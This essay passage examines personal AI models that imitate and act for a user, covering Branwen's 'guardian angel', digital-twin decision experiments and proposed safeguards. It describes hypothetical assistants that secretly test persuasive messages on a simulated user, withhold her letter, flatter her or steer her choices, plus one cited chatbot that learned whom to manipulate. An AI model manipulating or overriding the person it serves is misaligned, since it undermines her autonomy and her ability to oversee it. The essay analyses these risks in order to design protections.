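One of the most ambitious proposals for a personal model that protects its owner also involves asking Ana a question instead of guessing her answer from simulations. *Guardian Angels* (2026), by the essayist Gwern Branwen, describes an LLM that would imitate one person's personality, values and preferences, work on that person's behalf, and shield them from other people's attempts to influence them. Branwen has founded a startup to build it.

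### A model on its owner's side

Branwen explains the need for such a system with a story about his great-aunt. He phoned her several times and found her voicemail full. Her daughter told him this was deliberate. His great-aunt no longer trusted herself to recognise phone scams, so she screened everything through her daughter. Branwen expects AI to put most people in the same position within a few years, and a guardian angel would do this screening for them.

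The model would start from everything its owner had written, such as emails and chat logs, and would keep learning. An ordinary chatbot's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so a correction often has no lasting effect. Branwen would use "dynamic evaluation", training the LLM further on each new piece of text as it arrives. If Ana rewrote a draft, her changes would update the model's parameters.

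A guardian angel would also choose which questions to ask its user. Branwen suggests running several versions of the model and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If three versions put the chance that Ana would accept an invitation at 94%, 95% and 96%, the assistant could probably reply for her. If they gave 20%, 50% and 85%, it should ask her and train on the answer. The questions should fall to a few hard ones a day, but Branwen would not trust a system that never asked any. This is a good use for a personal model because it helps the assistant identify what it doesn't know about Ana.

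His argument for trusting the system is weaker. He calls a guardian angel trustworthy "by definition" because it shares its owner's values, but that doesn't show that any real system would share them. Behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants, so a model could predict Ana's emails well and still have learned the wrong values.

Branwen's experience shows how far off the goal is. He has written several million words of essays and notes and more than a million chat messages, yet he finds that current chatbots imitate him badly. He even thinks GPT-3 understood him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026. He blames the training that turns an LLM into a polite assistant, and expects that fine-tuning an LLM with more varied output would work better. He may be right, but in summer 2026 he was still exploring a first prototype. One of his tests is whether the prototype can turn a single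 sentence into an essay he would publish unchanged. Passing would show that it writes like him, but not that it would look after his interests.

A model with a perfect copy of Ana's values could still manipulate her. Her sister might share all her values and still hide the refusal letter, convinced that Ana was making a mistake by Ana's own standards. Branwen's separate principle of "Mental Sovereignty" forbids designing the system to manipulate, control or guide its owner in any way that does not derive from the owner. This protects Ana better than shared values do. But Branwen also wants the system to help people develop their ideals, and an assistant that knew Ana had once dreamed of living abroad could claim that a campaign to make her move derived from her own wishes.

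Screening creates a similar problem. A daughter who answers all her mother's calls can stop a scammer, but she can also stop an old friend. A faithful copy of Ana would fall for the same scams she does, so the protection would have to come from something other than likeness, such as checking every message without getting tired. Branwen speculates that a model with a settled identity would resist malicious instructions hidden in an email, because it would treat them as text instead of obeying them. Until someone tests this, Ana would at least need a way to see what her assistant had blocked.

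### Seeing more than one future

A personal model might also protect autonomy by helping people imagine their options. The digital life models that Register and colleagues propose would estimate how likely each outcome of a decision is and how much the person would value it. If moving abroad gave Ana a 60% chance of a life she would rate at 8 and a 40% chance of one she would rate at 3, its expected value would be 6 (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3), which she could compare with the figure for staying.

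Register and colleagues list three obstacles: the complexity of people's psychology, the way people and their surroundings affect each other, and changes in values. The ratings are the most doubtful part, because a transformative choice may change the standards by which Ana would judge her life. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. A simulation with a 90% chance of getting each of ten successive steps in a life story right would get the whole story right only about 35% of the time. Showing Ana a range of possible lives would therefore be more honest than showing her the most likely one in vivid detail.

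The vividness of a simulation also has effects. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name an important decision they were unsure about, with two options, and to say which they favoured. People in four of the five groups then talked to one or more AI versions of themselves, 30 years older, who had "lived through" a choice. Each avatar had the participant's artificially aged face and cloned voice. For the last group, the system also generated a third option from the participant's goals and values. Someone torn between medicine and engineering, for example, might meet a future self who had become a professor of bioengineering.

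| Group | Future selves | Result compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None; participants imagined the future with guidance | |
| Option A only | One | More people moved towards A |
| Option B only | One | More people moved towards B |
| Both options | Two | More people switched, in both directions |
| Both options and a new one | Three | More people chose the new option |

In the groups that met only one future self, people moved towards the option that self represented, whether or not it was the better choice. Any custodial AI could have the same effect. If Ana's assistant showed her only a contented older self in the new city, it would probably be steering her, even if that was its best forecast.

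Showing both futures removed the push toward one option but still led to extra switching. That switching might reflect better thinking or simply two persuasive conversations, and the experiment can't distinguish these because nobody knows which choices were right. The third avatar widened the choice, but a one-sentence suggestion of the same option might have done so as well. The groups averaged fewer than 40 people, and the main outcome was participants' stated choice immediately after the conversation.

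*Struggling with a hard life choice?*, a Science News column (Gupta, 2026), presents conversations with aged avatars as a guide for people paralysed by tough decisions, but the experiment gives less support to that use. People who already felt more in control of their lives were more willing to revise their choice, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that avatars may suit them better than people who are indecisive because they doubt their own abilities. Participants also valued an avatar's account of its achievements and sense of purpose more than its realistic appearance. An assistant might therefore be able to offer Ana a plain written comparison of several futures, without recommending one in her own voice.

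### Questions instead of nudges

Koralus wants AI systems to act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has considered the important questions but does not push a conclusion. The aim is "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means "relating to questions"). A person's judgement is in equilibrium if they would keep it no matter which relevant questions they considered next.

In one of his examples, a hurried customer of a food delivery service would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after thinking it over. A banner announcing today's most popular dish makes the customer worry about missing out and order that dish instead. The banner is true and removes no options, but it leads the customer to make a choice they would not have made on reflection.

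A student can consider all of a tutor's questions and still disagree without the tutor having failed. Similarly, Ana's assistant could ask whether she had checked the employer's policy on remote work, what she would miss most if she left, and what would have to change for her to accept. If she considered these questions and still wanted to refuse, the assistant would have done its job.

Questions can also manipulate people. Koralus accepts that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and requires the system to aim at the truth. But nobody can tell from the questions alone whether it does. An assistant could try 500 sequences of reasonable questions on Ana's model, then ask Ana the sequence that most often led the simulated Ana to take the job. Koralus cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues as an early sign that his goal is realistic. In that experiment, conversations with AI durably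 reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But the AI was instructed to change people's minds, so the result is better evidence for persuasion with facts than for tutoring. A more direct test would give similar people tutors with opposite opinions. If their decisions depended heavily on which tutor they had, the questions would be steering them.

Koralus also wants people to own and configure their systems and to choose between competing ones. Users could draw on sets of questions that different communities consider important. Ana, for example, might use one set from people who had emigrated and another from people who had decided not to.

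### When Ana rejects the model's picture of her

Questioning may end with Ana saying that the model has her wrong, which brings back Lang's Anchoring Problem of old values against new ones. Suppose the assistant reminds her that she wanted to live abroad, and she denies it. Lang distinguishes three explanations:

- The model was never accurate.
- It was accurate, but her values have changed.
- It is still accurate, and she is disowning an ambition because it has become difficult, or because she doesn't know herself well.

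If Ana is honest and understands herself, her words should distinguish the first two possibilities. "I never wanted that" suggests the model was wrong, while "I no longer want that" suggests her values changed. The third possibility can sound like either. Lang proposes that the adviser give its reasons, ask for hers, and expect a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and hard to account for. Ana has to support the claim that her values changed, but she doesn't have to defend the new values. The adviser may wait for better evidence before updating its model, but it may not veto her decision or coerce her.

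This works well for an adviser that only talks. A custodial AI also acts, so not updating its model could have consequences even without a veto. It might keep filling Ana's news feed with jobs abroad until she argued well enough that she had changed, which could be hard because people often can't explain why they have changed. The AI could avoid this by acting immediately on what she now says and raising any mismatch with its model only in conversation.

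Lang also worries that people will trust a machine's description of them too readily, accept something false, and then change to match it. The choice-blindness experiments make this a reasonable fear. Lang would let users decide how much the adviser may influence them, and by default would limit it to plain text and neutrally worded factual statements.

### Five conditions for permissible use

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm propose a "minimally viable permissibility principle" for when people may create and use a digital duplicate. They intend it to be acceptable to people with very different moral views. Under this principle, a duplicate that meets all five conditions is permissible, but one that fails a condition may still be permissible for other reasons.

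| Condition | What it requires | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | The person knows who is copying them and why, can inspect the duplicate before its release, and can withdraw consent later | Fails, because she accepted only general terms of service |
| Positive value | The duplicate does some good that other people could recognise, however small | Passes, because it helps with her correspondence |
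| Transparency | People who deal with the duplicate know what it is | Hard to apply, because only the assistant consults the model |
| Risk mitigation | Those in control take appropriate steps against harms such as identity theft and manipulation | Fails if the assistant uses the model to steer her |
| No need for the real person | The situation does not call for the person's own presence | Passes for a tax form, but not for comforting her sister |

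Danaher and Nyholm illustrate the last condition with the example of someone who sends a duplicate to chat with their spouse every evening. They expect risk mitigation to be the hardest condition to meet, because digital copies are easy to make and hard to destroy. They also stress that a permissible duplicate may still be a bad idea.

The principle is better suited to chatbots that stand in for someone than to models that work in the background. Its transparency condition concerns third parties who interact with the duplicate, but only the assistant interacts with Ana's. The assistant could therefore run a thousand secret trials without misleading any third party. Requiring consent to ongoing use would prevent this if Ana had to consent to particular uses. A safer principle would also require that she can find out what the assistant has asked her model and how the answers affected its treatment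 of her.

### Six safeguards

Developers could draw on these proposals to build several protections into Ana's assistant. The first is to let Ana hold her own model. If she had the only copy, the company could not pass it to an insurer or keep it after she closed her account. This addresses domination more directly than a promise of good behaviour would. Branwen doubts that most people want to run their own servers, and points out that relatives and thieves can get at a home computer. He prefers tamper-proof cloud servers that use encrypted connections and let owners verify what software is running. He also thinks designers should plan for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month in 2026, so wealthy people would be protected first. Even if Ana owned her model, an employer could demand access as a condition of a job, a stranger could build a cruder model from her public posts, and the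 company would probably still write the software updates.

Even if Ana holds her own model, an assistant could query it for purposes she hasn't agreed to. A second safeguard is therefore to limit queries to agreed purposes, in keeping with the context-specific approach of Hurshman and colleagues, and to log them. A log that the assistant could not edit would have shown her the hundreds of article selections it tried on the simulated Ana. But she won't read thousands of entries, so she would need a summary and perhaps an independent auditor, who would then see a very intimate record. Purposes can also be interpreted broadly, since "helping Ana decide" could cover both informing and steering her. And if the developer fine-tunes the assistant itself on her messages, as in a guardian angel, the assistant can use what it has learned about her without making a separate query, so the log would not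 record that use.

Third, the assistant should show how reliable each prediction is and let Ana contest it. Otherwise, a statement like "You would be glad you moved" could sound more authoritative than it is. The assistant might be able to report that 70 of its last 100 forecasts about evening reminders were right, but it has no record on moving abroad and should tell her so. It should also show what it would have predicted for anyone of her age and occupation, so she could see how much of the forecast was about her. If she disagreed, it could store her objection beside the prediction and send both to anyone who consulted the model later. A good record on small choices could still give her too much confidence in forecasts about large ones. Branwen would judge a guardian angel partly by how often its owner endorses its answers, but that figure would also rise if the assistant flattered Ana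 or if she came to resemble its predictions.

A fourth rule would forbid the assistant from using the model to find the most persuasive message. It could test whether the simulated Ana understood an explanation of the contract, but could not select a message because it made her more likely to sign. This would prevent a search for her weak points, which a notice about personalisation would not. The boundary is sometimes unclear, because a clearer explanation may also be more persuasive, but an auditor could check whether the search scored messages on Ana's ability to state the notice period or on her acceptance of the contract. The rule would not have prevented the manipulation by Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned whom to manipulate from users' ratings, without running any trials on a personal model. Developers would therefore also have to apply the restriction to training, and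 avoid rewarding the assistant for later satisfaction that it could produce by changing Ana.

The fifth safeguard, letting old data expire, protects Ana from being held to a past self. The assistant could delete old records or reduce their weight gradually:

weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

If the weight a model gives each message halved every two years, a ten-year-old message would count for one thirty-second as much as a new one. Ana's old refusals to speak in public would lose influence, as long as the assistant did not keep declining invitations for her and recording those refusals as hers. Phasing out old data can also remove useful evidence, such as the record of a year Ana once spent working abroad, so people should be able to mark exceptions.

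Expiry conflicts with Branwen's design, which stores everything in a log that only grows. He also acknowledges that making an LLM unlearn something is difficult. But his system could retrain from the log whenever its owner upgraded the underlying LLM, and the developer could leave expired entries out of that retraining. Between upgrades, the model would still contain traces of expired entries.

An assistant could follow all five of these rules and still hold back Ana's letter, as long as it did so openly and logged the decision. The sixth safeguard is therefore that a competent adult's refusal is final. The assistant could still pause a suspicious payment long enough to ask Ana about it, but once she had the facts and confirmed her decision, it would have to comply. Ana could still change her mind, but to avoid wearing her down, the assistant could reopen the subject only if she asked or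 if it had new information.

This leaves open who decides whether someone is competent. The assistant should not infer that a person is incompetent because they disagree with the model. Doctors and courts already assess competence, and a personal model is no good reason to give that power to the company that built it. Instructions to ignore one's later wishes, like those Ulysses gave his crew, are a harder case because the same competent person makes both the earlier and the later decision.

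Under these rules, the assistant could tell Ana that the employer allows remote work, show her its untested forecast, and ask whether either changed her mind. If she said no, it would send the letter. If the forecast was right, the rules will have kept her from a job she would have been glad to take.
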